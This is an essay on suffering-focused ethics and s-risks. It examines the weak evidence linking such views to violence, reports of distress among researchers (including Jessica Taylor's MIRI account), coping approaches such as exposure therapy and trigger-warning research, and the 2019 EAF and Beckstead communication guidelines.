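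Suffering-focused writers had addressed antinatalists long before the bombing. In 2015, Magnus Vinding, now at the Center for Reducing Suffering, published a book about antinatalism and argued in it that negative utilitarians should not aim for human extinction. Knutsson cites the book for the point that if humans survive, they may one day reduce the suffering of wild animals. Nobody knows whether such arguments would have reached Bartkus or changed his mind.

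News outlets have also linked people associated with the Zizians to several killings in the United States. The reported circumstances include a dispute with a landlord and a confrontation with border agents, and neither resembles an attempt to reduce suffering by ending life. The New York Times quoted a post by Ziz LaSota about her fear of torture if she kept trying to save the world. These reports may show that unusual ideas about AI and ethics played a part in the group's life, but they do not establish a link to negative utilitarianism, and it would be unfair to count these deaths against that view.

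### What a few cases can show

Knowing whether a belief makes people more violent would require knowing how many people hold it, how many of them become violent, and how often similar people without the belief become violent. None of these numbers is available for suffering-focused ethics.

Suppose that one person in a million carries out a terrorist attack in a given decade, and that 50,000 people hold some unusual view that has no effect on violence. The expected number of attackers among them is 0.05, so there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them will carry out an attack. If one does, the group's rate of attacks will be at least twenty times the average, which looks alarming. But if there are a hundred unusual views with 50,000 followers each, about five will have an attacker among their followers by chance alone, and reporters will write about those five and not the other 95.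 For a view with a million followers, the expected number of attackers is one.

The size of the group depends on which belief one counts. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, surveys suggest that many ordinary people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. If that broad belief is to blame, it has led to only a handful of attacks among the many millions of people who hold it. Strict negative utilitarians must be far fewer, and people who hold the whole NNT combination fewer still. Even one attack from a group that small would be significant, but an investigator would have to show that the attacker held all three beliefs, and the label "nihilistic" is too vague to establish that.

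A lonely and angry man may become violent because he has read that life is not worth creating, or he may look for a doctrine that suits what he already feels. His computer would hold the same books and messages in either case, so researchers could only tell the two apart by comparing him with equally angry people who never came across the doctrine.

Even if 300 people had held the dangerous combination and none had attacked anyone, each could still have had a 1% chance of violence, since the chance that none of them would attack is then about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A 1% chance would be tolerable for most kinds of harm, but not for the death of everyone.

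Small attacks are a poor guide to whether suffering-focused ethics could motivate mass violence. They give some evidence of how often people are willing to kill for an idea, but a person who wanted to end all life would also need the means, which nobody acting alone has today. If such means ever become easy to obtain, anyone with a reason to use them will be a threat, including religious and political fanatics, who have killed far more people than any reader of moral philosophy has.

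## Reports of distress among people who study worst-case futures

Several people who think about s-risks have said publicly that the subject frightened them or made them turn away from it, and one former MIRI researcher links it to a psychotic break. Nearly all of these reports are anecdotes. Most come from people who were also worried about human extinction or about AI in general, so it is hard to tell how much s-risks contributed to their distress.

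### Fear, rumination, avoidance and burnout

Temporary fear is probably the most common kind of distress and the least recorded, since people rarely write about worries they no longer have. One exception is a doctoral student in clinical psychology who wrote on LessWrong that they had been "pretty worried about s-risks" for a period but had recently gotten past the worry.

The student was writing to an AI researcher who was still worried. Other users had tried to console the researcher by suggesting that the universe may be so large, or branch so often, that humanity survives somewhere. The researcher found this slightly comforting about extinction, but not about s-risks or being tortured personally. That makes sense, because survivors elsewhere may make up for a lost future, but they don't help someone who is suffering here. The researcher had also slept badly while reading *The Precipice*,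 Toby Ord's book on existential risks, at bedtime. A girlfriend suggested that the book might be the reason, and the sleep problems ended when the researcher stopped reading it.

This persistent worry may not be what psychologists call intrusive thoughts, which are unwanted and hard to dismiss. The experience of the person behind the basilisk nightmare story, who was anxious on and off about related ideas, is closer to intrusive thoughts. Detailed first-person accounts of intrusive thoughts about s-risks are hard to find. People who have such thoughts may not want to describe them, especially if they believe that doing so could hurt somebody.

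Avoidance is easier to document. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about living with the possibility of human extinction, a parent admitted to having hardly looked at s-risks from AI because the idea of a son suffering without end was "absolutely intolerable". The parent had read a detailed forecast of an AI catastrophe and ended up in tears. The parent also worried that dwelling on such things might permanently damage the ability to enjoy life, but could not say whether this worry was realistic or paranoid. People who avoid the subject this completely never join the field, so a survey of its researchers would miss some of the people the subject upsets most.

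Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work. The first-person reports of it come from people with broader concerns than s-risks. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg for the 80,000 Hours podcast, told him it seemed true to her that people who are not doing more should feel guilty. Greenberg said that people who feel this guilt often become frightened and work extremely hard until they burn out and have to rest, and then start again.

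### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes a psychotic break she had in the autumn of 2017, some months after leaving. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI.) Taylor believed that she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed large parts of the world and was living in a hell of her own creation. For several days she could not move, afraid that doing so would harm the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and then had severe depression for months.

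Two months later, Taylor wrote a longer account, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), to explain what she thought had caused this. She writes that MIRI expected its researchers to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that someone might cause a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. Her colleagues considered this unlikely, but bad enough to affect their decisions. Yudkowsky had written about ways to keep an AI from pursuing the exact opposite of human values. Nate Soares, her boss, talked about "hellscapes" that an AI might create if it understood that consciousness mattered to people but badly misunderstood what they wanted.

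Taylor concluded that it could be very important to imagine herself as the person about to build the worst possible AI, so that she could avoid becoming that person. She says this kept her under extreme stress and blurred the line between real and imagined situations. She became psychotic and believed that she had created hell, which she calls "a natural extension of this line of thought".

A critic in the discussion doubted this and guessed that fewer than one in twenty people who have heard of such a scenario come to fear that their own actions might create it. Another asked whether anyone at MIRI had told her she needed to imagine these futures in graphic detail. She said no, but added that how bad the futures are depends on the details. She had also written that a breakdown was not inevitable.

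Taylor thinks the main problem was encountering frightening ideas while being mostly unable to talk about them, rather than the ideas themselves. She says that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since some projects were secret, and to go through an executive instead. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, because open discussion might make it arrive sooner and endanger everyone. After more than a year of this, she came to believe that she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements".

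Taylor says Soares told her in one conversation that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already out there. He encouraged her to work out how to put them together, she says, but gave no hints because they would be dangerous. She considered the task far beyond her. Soares has since replied that he did not mean it was probable that the pieces were already out there, and that he did not expect either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time.

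Taylor's complaint about secrecy is partly that MIRI's staff could not judge whether it was necessary, because the facts they needed were also secret. Employees who suspected that the danger was exaggerated had no way to check, and nobody could tell those who believed in it when they had gone too far. Taylor says that she has become calmer the more she has talked about her experience, and that, as far as she knows, talking about it has not harmed her listeners.

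Taylor makes a more serious charge, that people treated the circumstances of two suicides in her wider social circle as information hazards. She writes that an acquaintance made her promise secrecy before telling her about one of them. A critic answered that people seldom discuss suicide anyway, so no conspiracy is needed to explain their silence. Taylor said she meant something passive, with many people each turning their attention away.

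### Scott Alexander's explanation

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offered a different explanation in a comment on Taylor's first post. Readers eventually gave his comment 382 points and her post 61.

Alexander traced the problem to people around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who later criticised it. He said this group believed that ordinary society was deeply corrupt and traumatising, and tried to free people from it with difficult conversations and often psychedelic drugs. He thought the drugs, together with paranoia about MIRI and CFAR, had caused the psychoses. Taylor had mentioned at least three other people close to the two organisations who had been in psychiatric institutions. Alexander said that most, perhaps all, of the people in her cluster were involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians. He thought the cases seemed connected to MIRI only because Vassar's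 circle recruited from the people around it. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for some of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased.

Taylor disputes most of it. She was taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. She had also already noticed people around her behaving in ways she considered harmful, and was relieved to discuss this with him. She knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without talking much to either Vassar or Ziz LaSota. She does say that a medication Vassar suggested for her sleep made her psychosis worse, though she thinks it was a reasonable guess. Two other people who knew Vassar and had been psychotic wrote that he was not the main cause. One of them blamed her own casual drug use, for which Vassar had told her off.

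Alexander later added that he had spoken to Vassar, who denied the charge. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread. According to a later comment on LessWrong, Alexander eventually decided that the connection was mostly correlation, and apologised to Vassar and Taylor.

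Neither side can isolate a cause, because Taylor encountered the worst-case scenarios, the secrecy and the criticism of MIRI together. Shortly before she began to hallucinate, she had also taken a psychedelic drug and lost three nights of sleep. Either can bring on psychosis in people who have never heard of s-risks. The content of a delusion is also a poor guide to its cause. A devout person who becomes psychotic may believe she is damned, but this does not show that going to church made her ill. Taylor's belief that she had created hell shows what had been on her mind, and the scenarios may have made the episode more frightening even if they did not start it.

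The number of cases is also inconclusive. In the discussion, Taylor mentioned an estimate that about 3% of people have a psychotic break in their lifetimes, so about three cases would be expected among 100 former employees. If there were only 30, the chance of three or more would be about 6%. The cases occurred within a few years, which makes the cluster more surprising, but psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and many people in this community were young. A proper calculation would require knowing how many people worked at MIRI, their ages, and how many became ill.

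Press coverage has linked the illness more directly to fear of catastrophe. A Bloomberg passage quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023) reported that some AI researchers believed apocalypse-related stress was contributing to psychotic breaks, and gave Taylor as its example. Taylor partly agrees, but she puts more of the blame on not being able to talk.

### Surveys

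Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider especially important. By Rodriguez's account, the sample was broader than AI safety, though others have cited the results as if they were about AI safety alone. The median respondent reported six psychological problems, and 52% said such problems had hurt their effectiveness at work at least moderately. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. More often, respondents kept working but found it hard to rest or stay motivated.

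The survey did not report results for s-risk researchers separately. Few people work explicitly on s-risks, so the sample probably included hardly any. Even a survey of the whole field would be small, and respondents might recognise one another's answers.

Even for the wider group, the figures are rough. If the 80 respondents were a random sample, the 59% who reported burnout would be consistent with a true rate from about 48% to 70%. But people with problems may be more willing to answer questions about them, which would make the rate look too high. People who have already left because of burnout are harder to reach, which would make it look too low.

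There was also no comparison group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to supply one from studies of early-career academics, but used an AI model to find the figures, so they may be unreliable.

| | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60% | 42% had frequent thoughts of this kind |
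| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder; in another study, 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% and 27% had symptoms of depression, in two studies |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems |

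The questions differ too much to say which group is worse off. A person can be worried without having symptoms of an anxiety disorder, for example. But the distress among Greenberg's respondents is not obviously unusual for ambitious young people in competitive jobs. The commenter pointed out that it is flattering to blame the distress on the importance of the work, and that long hours and competition for status may explain much of it.

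Another commenter replied that academia has low pay and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded, so similar rates of distress might mean that the subject matter does add to it. The first commenter was not convinced. By one estimate, dedicated AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else.

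A better test would compare people who have similar jobs but study different things, such as a researcher on a short contract who studies s-risks and another on a short contract who studies how to make language models more accurate. Until someone does this, the surveys can show that distress is common around this kind of work, but not how much of it comes from thinking about terrible futures.

### How the subject could cause distress

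People respond more strongly to one vivid scene, such as a parent's image of a single child, than to 10²⁵ unhappy beings, which nobody can picture. Taylor mentions an essay that asked readers to imagine extreme pain to convince them that the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness. She was also disturbed by a chapter depicting hell in a fantasy novel by Scott Alexander. If imagery causes most of the harm, a reader's state of mind may depend less on the scale that makes something an s-risk than on how the author describes a single victim.

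The scale of s-risks also makes reassurance less effective. Someone who fears she has a 10% chance of losing her job will usually feel better if she learns the chance is only 1%. But suppose an s-risk has a one in a million chance of creating 10²⁵ victims, so the expected number is 10¹⁹. If the risk turns out to be a thousand times less likely, the expected number is still 10¹⁶, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Someone who bases her worry on expected suffering will get little comfort from hearing that the scenario is very improbable.

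She also has little control over it. Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action and harms their health and judgement if it continues for months. The danger from s-risks is never clearly over, and hardly anyone knows what to do about them. Some of his respondents said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work. This fits the idea that helplessness is part of the problem, though people who already felt better may also have found it easier to start.

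Scrupulosity is obsessive worry about having done something wrong. A mildly scrupulous person might keep checking that she has not accidentally insulted a colleague. If she believes that a careless blog post could affect astronomical numbers of beings, she has far more to check, and she can never establish that she has done no harm. The idea of an information hazard can make this worse, because it implies that even telling someone about her worry might be wrong. Taylor describes being highly scrupulous about writing anything even slightly critical of MIRI. In Greenberg's survey, 56% of respondents reported guilt.

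Confidentiality then cuts her off from people who could tell her that she is being unreasonable, even without an employer's strict rules. When the psychology student on LessWrong offered to talk to the worried researcher, the student added that they had probably read most of the same material, so there was no need to worry about having a "hazardous effect". The student evidently expected that the researcher might otherwise stay silent for fear of harming a listener. S-risk researchers who keep their most worrying scenarios private may have only a handful of colleagues they can talk to about what troubles them.

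The subject may also attract people who are already vulnerable. Suppose 1,000 people read an introduction to s-risks, and 100 of them are prone to anxiety. If 40% of the anxious readers keep reading but only 10% of the others do, 40 of the 130 people who continue are prone to anxiety. Their share has risen from 10% to 31%, even though reading has made no one more anxious. People who have suffered a great deal may likewise be more inclined to adopt suffering-focused ethics.

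Commenters on Taylor's posts made a similar argument about the LessWrong community, which they thought had unusually high rates of several psychiatric and developmental conditions. This might explain some of the cases, but a text that is harmless to most readers could still harm anxious ones, and it will reach them more often if they are more likely to keep reading. Some of the most easily upset people stop reading at once, which reduces their exposure.

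### Content moderators, climate anxiety and nuclear war

Content moderators remove violent and abusive posts from social media, and some spend whole working days looking at them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. In a survey of moderators published in 2024, Ruth Spence and colleagues found more psychological distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. This would be expected if exposure does harm, but distressed people may also remember more of what they saw.

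Moderators are a weak comparison for people who study s-risks. Moderators see real victims, while people who study s-risks mostly read abstract descriptions of events that have not happened and may never happen. Moderators also often have strict quotas and little choice about what they look at next, whereas a researcher can usually stop reading. The comparison applies, if at all, to vivid material such as graphic fiction or detailed scenarios, and has little bearing on an essay about definitions or probabilities.

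Fear of climate change is closer to fear of s-risks, because it is also about the future. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Fear of a large and distant danger can therefore interfere with ordinary life for many people who don't research it. But climate change is already happening, and some respondents lived in places where its effects were severe. It is also widely known, so a worried teenager can find friends, teachers and campaigns that take the worry seriously, while someone worried about s-risks may have to explain what they are before getting any sympathy.

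Greenberg compares today's fears about AI with the fear of nuclear war in the early 1960s, and with his grandfather's belief that the Nazis would conquer the world. He says that some people acted well under such threats and others let fear disable them, but he gives no figures for how many responded in each way. His grandfather had an enemy he could fight, and the war ended within a few years, whereas a researcher who fears what a civilisation might do centuries from now will not live to find out whether the fear was justified.

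## What reduces the distress

Most advice for distress about s-risks comes from the treatment of other fears or from personal accounts of learning to live with the prospect of human extinction. In controlled experiments, psychologists have tested warnings placed before a text, with disappointing results, though the experiments used other kinds of material.

### Warnings

A warning might make a text less upsetting by helping readers brace themselves, or it might persuade the most vulnerable to stop reading. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) pooled the experiments on both. Warnings made no difference to how upset people were by the material or how much they learned from it, but reliably made them feel worse while they waited to see it. Warnings either had no effect on whether people avoided the material or, under certain circumstances,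 made them more likely to look. Medical Xpress (2023) mentions a possible "forbidden fruit" effect, which would also fit the fame of the banned basilisk.

The evidence on trigger warnings is limited. A meta-analysis searched 407 records and only 12 reports qualified, according to Nordot's *Trigger warnings do not work, according to recent meta-analysis*. The researchers advise against using warnings as a mental-health tool, according to Life in Mind's summary of the work.

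In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 44% thought it would improve their understanding. The experiments support neither belief, but they do show that warnings make people more apprehensive, as 60% of the students expected.

*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a trial in which Kimble, Koide and Flack gave 123 undergraduates a positive, negative or neutral warning, then a passage about physical and sexual assault. Distress was highest just after reading and lower 2 and 14 days later, whichever warning the students had seen. Those who met the criteria for a provisional diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder were more distressed each time, probably because of symptoms they already had.

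These results may not carry over to s-risks. The meta-analysis covered warnings about material that might stir up memories or emotions from past experiences, whereas s-risk readers usually fear something that has not happened. They may also be calm while reading and start to worry a week later, after searching for more. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, earlier work concentrated on trauma, and Bridgland wants to study people with other conditions.

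Even if warnings don't reduce distress, they let readers choose whether to take the risk, which matters ethically. A writer can note plainly that one part of an essay describes a disturbing scenario and that readers can skip it without losing the argument. Claiming that the idea has driven people mad is much worse, because it tempts curious readers and, in the basilisk's case, the evidence doesn't support it.

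### Less vivid detail and honest probabilities

If one imagined victim upsets people more than an enormous number does, leaving that victim out of a summary should prevent some distress. The evidence for this is indirect, but leaving the victim out does little harm. Someone deciding whether to fund research on s-risks needs to know what might cause them, how likely they are and what could prevent them, but doesn't need a description of pain. An author who argues that the worst suffering outweighs any happiness may need to include one, and can put it on a separate page. Some readers will still imagine the details themselves, as Taylor did without anyone at MIRI asking her to.

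Comparing probabilities might help readers who overestimate the danger. An essay in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) sets a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse beside the lifetime chances of dying in a car crash (about 1%), of an opioid overdose in the United States (1.5%) and of cancer (14%). People make plans despite these risks, so they can do so despite the risk from AI too.

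Comparing a fear with the evidence helps someone who hasn't done so before. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this exercise, common in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence at length and concluded that the danger is real. More reading can also make the distress worse. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* describes finding forecasts of death within three years, within ten years and not at all, and compares them to "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors".

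Frightened readers often merge the chance that an s-risk happens with the chance that it happens to them. Writers can separate the two, even though nobody has figures for s-risks as solid as those for car crashes. Many scenarios concern simulated minds, animals or people in the distant future. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an s-risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning this century, and that if it did, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that people now alive were among the victims. The chance that an s-risk begins this century and harms people now alive is then 1 in 100,000. This doesn't make s-risks less important, but it may reassure someone who mainly fears for themselves.

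### Habits and tasks at work

Researchers can't avoid the subject, but few of their tasks require them to picture torture. Someone studying when an extorter will carry out a threat can represent the harm as a number in a table. An employer could say this explicitly, because a conscientious person may otherwise assume that avoiding the details means not taking the work seriously.

In Rodriguez, Moore and Harris's *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (2023), Boettcher, a clinical psychologist who mainly treats people trying to do good with their careers, recommends scheduling time to worry. During that time the person plans something useful or, if there is nothing to do, sits with the feeling or talks to a friend. If the worry returns at another time, such as during a concert, they remind themselves that they will get to it tomorrow. This works better than banning the thought,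 since trying not to think of something brings it to mind.

Greenberg similarly limits his news, using a service that sends him one story a day. He suggests that people who work on AI pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, checking an alarming article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

Working on tractable questions addresses helplessness. Greenberg compares it to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients predict how much they will enjoy an activity, do it, and then rate their enjoyment. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. Some respondents to his survey complained that it gave them no way to say that their work had improved their mental health. An s-risk researcher might therefore choose a question that an experiment can answer in a few months instead of trying to estimate the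 total probability of all s-risks, a task nobody can finish. For example, the researcher could test whether a language model reacts to a surrogate threat as it would to the original.

But work can become another way of trying to get rid of fear. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Boettcher has noticed herself believing that any unused energy is a moral error, and says that acting on this belief leaves a person constantly close to exhaustion.

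### Therapists, colleagues and confidentiality

Therapy in general has strong evidence behind it. Boettcher puts its average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations compared with no treatment, which means the average treated person is better off than about 79% of untreated people. The type of therapy matters less than whether the client trusts the therapist, feels understood and expects the treatment to work. That is a reason to look for a therapist who won't dismiss the subject as science fiction. Many therapists offer a free first call, so a client can check this before committing.

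The forum post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* calls for a vetted network of therapists who know the field, because its author had found the existing directories unhelpful. A shortage may not be the main problem. A coach replied that one directory listed 80 providers, but that only about a dozen people from the effective altruism community had asked about coaching in nearly five years, not counting those met at conferences. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs free peer-led CBT groups, says that by its own figures its programme may add four to eight productive hours a week. Those figures cover ambitious altruists in general.

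Support of this kind conflicts with secrecy, but a researcher whose worst fear comes from an unpublished scenario can still describe much of her distress. She could tell a therapist, "I spend my days on futures in which enormous numbers of people suffer, and I have stopped sleeping." That is enough for the therapist to start helping, and it reveals nothing that could help an extorter. Her employer could also name a colleague she is allowed to discuss everything with, and agree in advance on a therapist who will keep the details confidential.

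Rules about what not to discuss need clear limits, especially for scrupulous people. If an employer says which facts are secret, an employee knows she may talk about everything else. If the rule is only to be careful, she may also stop talking about her own feelings. Her silence then works like a compulsion, because it briefly relieves her fear of doing harm.

Another commenter on the forum post, who had worked in a different safety-critical industry, described regular meetings where people from competing organisations worked through shared technical problems. Participants protected trade secrets and did not meet for emotional support, but the meetings made the commenter feel less alone. A similar group might help s-risk researchers more than a wellbeing programme at any one of their small organisations.

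### When the fear is obsessive

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that frighten them, and do things over and over to relieve the fear. Suppose Leo, who is prone to this, reads about Roko's basilisk and can't stop wondering whether an AI will punish him. He looks for a refutation, finds one and feels better. In the evening he thinks of a version in which the AI has different motives, and looks again. Because searching brings relief each time, he searches more.

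Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend constantly checks the forecast and flies only in perfect weather, so he never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe after a lot of checking. Leo similarly learns that he can bear the thought of the basilisk only if someone has just disproved it.

A clear refutation of the basilisk helps someone who has never seen one, like the reader who said that Yudkowsky's explanation had cleared things up. But more debunking can't end the distress of someone who keeps worrying, because there is always another variant. Some arguments against the basilisk suggest new variants, such as rival AIs that each punish people for helping the others. Yudkowsky's remark that he was holding back some objections could also keep an anxious reader searching. If someone asks the same question the next day with a small change,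 another answer probably won't help, and a friend would do better to say so kindly and suggest a walk.

Exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD, addresses Leo's searching without trying to settle the argument about AI. He and his therapist might start with something mildly frightening, such as a short paragraph about the basilisk. He reads it and then doesn't look for a refutation, ask his partner for comfort or argue with himself. His anxiety rises and, if he does nothing to escape it, eventually falls. Over several sessions he moves on to harder material.

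Small evasions can undo the benefit of exposure. Boettcher gives the example of someone who walks past a spider at the zoo with her eyes half closed, reassuring herself that she can always run away. Leo would be doing the same if he read the paragraph with a refutation open in another window. Therapists once measured progress by how far distress fell, but Boettcher cares more about whether people become willing to feel discomfort and still choose what to do next. She also says that understanding a psychological problem intellectually does almost nothing to overcome it, which people who enjoy arguing about decision theory may find hard to accept.

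In the Greenberg interview, Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is quite safe and existential risks are not. Nobody can show Leo that the future will be free of s-risks, but he can learn that searching doesn't make him safer and that he can live without certainty. Someone who checks the stove forty times a day is in much the same position, since no therapist can promise that her house will never burn down.

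Therapists developed exposure therapy for phobias, panic, social anxiety and OCD, so using it for fear of s-risks is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one when the fear follows the same pattern. Sitting alone and imagining horrors is not exposure therapy and may only be more rumination. Someone convinced that they have already caused a catastrophe needs a psychiatrist, and anyone whose fear has led to thoughts of suicide should contact a doctor or a crisis line straight away.

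### Facing the subject or leaving it

Scammell and DivineMango collected contradictory advice. The essayist Valentine argues that most discussion of AI risk on LessWrong is people using intense thought to hide from pain they feel in their bodies, and that those who are worn out should leave the discussion. Others tell readers to look at the danger directly and draw determination from it. Scammell and DivineMango say that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another.

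One way to choose between avoiding the subject and facing it is to consider how much a person gives up by avoiding it. A parent who can't bear to read about s-risks from AI gives up very little by reading something else. A person who has stopped seeing friends in case they mention AI has lost a great deal, and would probably be better off facing the fear with help. Avoidance also works better for people who are tired or sad than for people with obsessive thoughts, whose thoughts will continue after they leave the discussion.

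In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky says he copes with the expected end of the world partly by deciding to stay sane. He thinks people who expect to go mad are more likely to do so, and he refuses to expect it of himself. He doubts that many others can copy him, and accepts that some problems need medication. One commenter found it useful to notice that melodrama was optional. Another objected that when the world no longer makes sense, people need to know what to do as well as what not to do.

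Gretta Duleba, a relationship counselor, recommends grieving. In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), she describes thinking in detail about the future she had hoped for, letting the anger and sadness rise and fall, then drinking some water, resting and getting on with her day. She repeats this because grieving takes more than one sitting. A commenter thought people could reach acceptance without grieving.

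Duleba also tells her readers they may work on something unrelated to the catastrophe they fear. This is harder to accept in a field of fewer than 50 people, where one departure removes at least 2% of the workforce. But a researcher who can no longer sleep or concentrate contributes little by staying. An employer can make leaving easier by offering other work without asking for an explanation.

One reader of Duleba's essay decided to leave LessWrong and advised anyone who was not going to solve the problem to consider doing the same. The reader envied their spouse, who had never heard of these ideas. Duleba wished the reader well and hoped they could find someone to talk to who already knew about the danger, so that they would not be afraid of harming that person.

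## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over them

Warnings, therapy and a change of job can help people who find the subject frightening, but they don't address the risk that a reader might act on a bleak argument. In 2019 two organisations tried to reduce that risk by changing what people wrote. EAF wrote guidelines for authors who discuss the future from a suffering-focused point of view. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document for longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is one of the most important things people can do. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million.

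Both documents were private. Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, criticised them publicly in October, and EAF published its guidelines in December. The guidelines and the grant were connected, and EAF mentioned them together, but there is no proof that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines.

### Beckstead's advice to longtermists

Beckstead wrote mainly for effective altruist organisations that publish articles about extinction and the far future. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still face a future containing "significant tragedy/suffering". He gave four possible causes: bad values inherited from earlier cultures, AI systems that don't do what their developers intended, conflict involving very capable AI systems, and a single world power that rules on poor principles.

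Beckstead also asked writers to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. Suppose a charity writes that extinction would be a terrible loss because trillions of people would never be born. This assumes that it is very good for many happy people to exist in the future, and that future lives will be good on average. Following this advice, the charity would tell readers that its conclusion depends on both assumptions.

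He put one recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF. He advised writers to mention, where appropriate, ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as research on making AI failures less harmful. The advice applied only if they were comfortable doing so, their audience was open to unusual ideas, and they followed EAF's guidelines. He also suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask for comments from someone who knew the s-risk perspective, such as Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor of EAF.

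If cooperation conflicted with promoting the truth, Beckstead wanted writers to choose the truth. He thought the advice would be counterproductive if it led people to cite work that didn't deserve it or to support proposals they found unpromising.

To enforce the "bright line" against violence, he also asked readers to tell one of two named people if anyone advocated, pursued or seriously discussed it, though discussion alone would not be grounds for exclusion. His simple test was whether he would expect the act to be illegal. He left some cases open, such as an animal activist who breaks into a farm to rescue hens and severely injures a guard in self-defence. Vollmer and colleagues included almost the same passage in EAF's guidelines, with Vollmer as the contact.

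80,000 Hours, CFAR, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) endorsed Beckstead's guidelines. So did Bostrom, Ord, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Beckstead wanted to reach two research institutes at Oxford University as well, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Neither institute is listed as an endorser, though Bostrom, who led FHI, endorsed the guidelines in his own name. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, compared Knutsson's discomfort as an academic to "GPI's reservations".

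### EAF's advice to suffering-focused writers

Vollmer and colleagues wanted fewer people to hold the NNT combination of beliefs, which they thought made harmful behaviour much more likely. They advised writers to ask whether somebody could come away from a text thinking that it might be good to cause human extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They also advised writers to consider people who hear about the text second-hand, since ideas change as they are passed on.

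Under the guidelines, authors should reconsider publishing a text if its central idea makes causing extinction seem praiseworthy, draws attention to the option or suggests methods. The links in this passage include Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument and an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", apparently as examples of risky content.

Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". For instance, a researcher who had planned an essay on whether future misery will outweigh future happiness would instead write about how to stop AI systems from carrying out threats. Vollmer's group thought this would do about as much good with less risk, because many theoretical articles already existed. Researchers could still share riskier texts privately,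 and EAF had raised awareness of s-risks this way.

The guidelines asked authors who were set on discussing fundamental questions to present some of the strongest opposing arguments, even where academic norms would not require it, and, where appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. The second request is odd for a philosophy paper, because an argument's popularity among effective altruists is little reason to believe it.

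Under the guidelines, authors should include vivid descriptions of suffering only where their main point requires them, because such scenes might provoke rash decisions or make bad outcomes seem more likely than they are. The checklist at the end includes the advice to "model your least sophisticated reader". EAF was working on a new definition of s-risks and asked anyone planning to write about them to get in touch first.

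The guidelines covered personal blogs, social media, books, talks, meetups and scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues said they did not want anyone to lie or distort their views, and that honesty should take priority when it conflicts with cooperation. But the main objection to the guidelines is that they encourage people to leave things out, and the honesty rule doesn't address this, because a pessimist can avoid mentioning her pessimism without lying.

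### From the first draft to publication

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | EAF writes the first version of its guidelines |
| May | EAF holds a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 AI researchers |
| 3 July | Beckstead makes the last update to his guidelines |
| 18 July | Torges sends both documents to Knutsson |
| July | Open Philanthropy awards EAF $1 million over two years |
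| 29 July | Knutsson proposes that FRI remove him from its website |
| 10 September | EAF updates its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his criticism |
| December | EAF publishes its guidelines |
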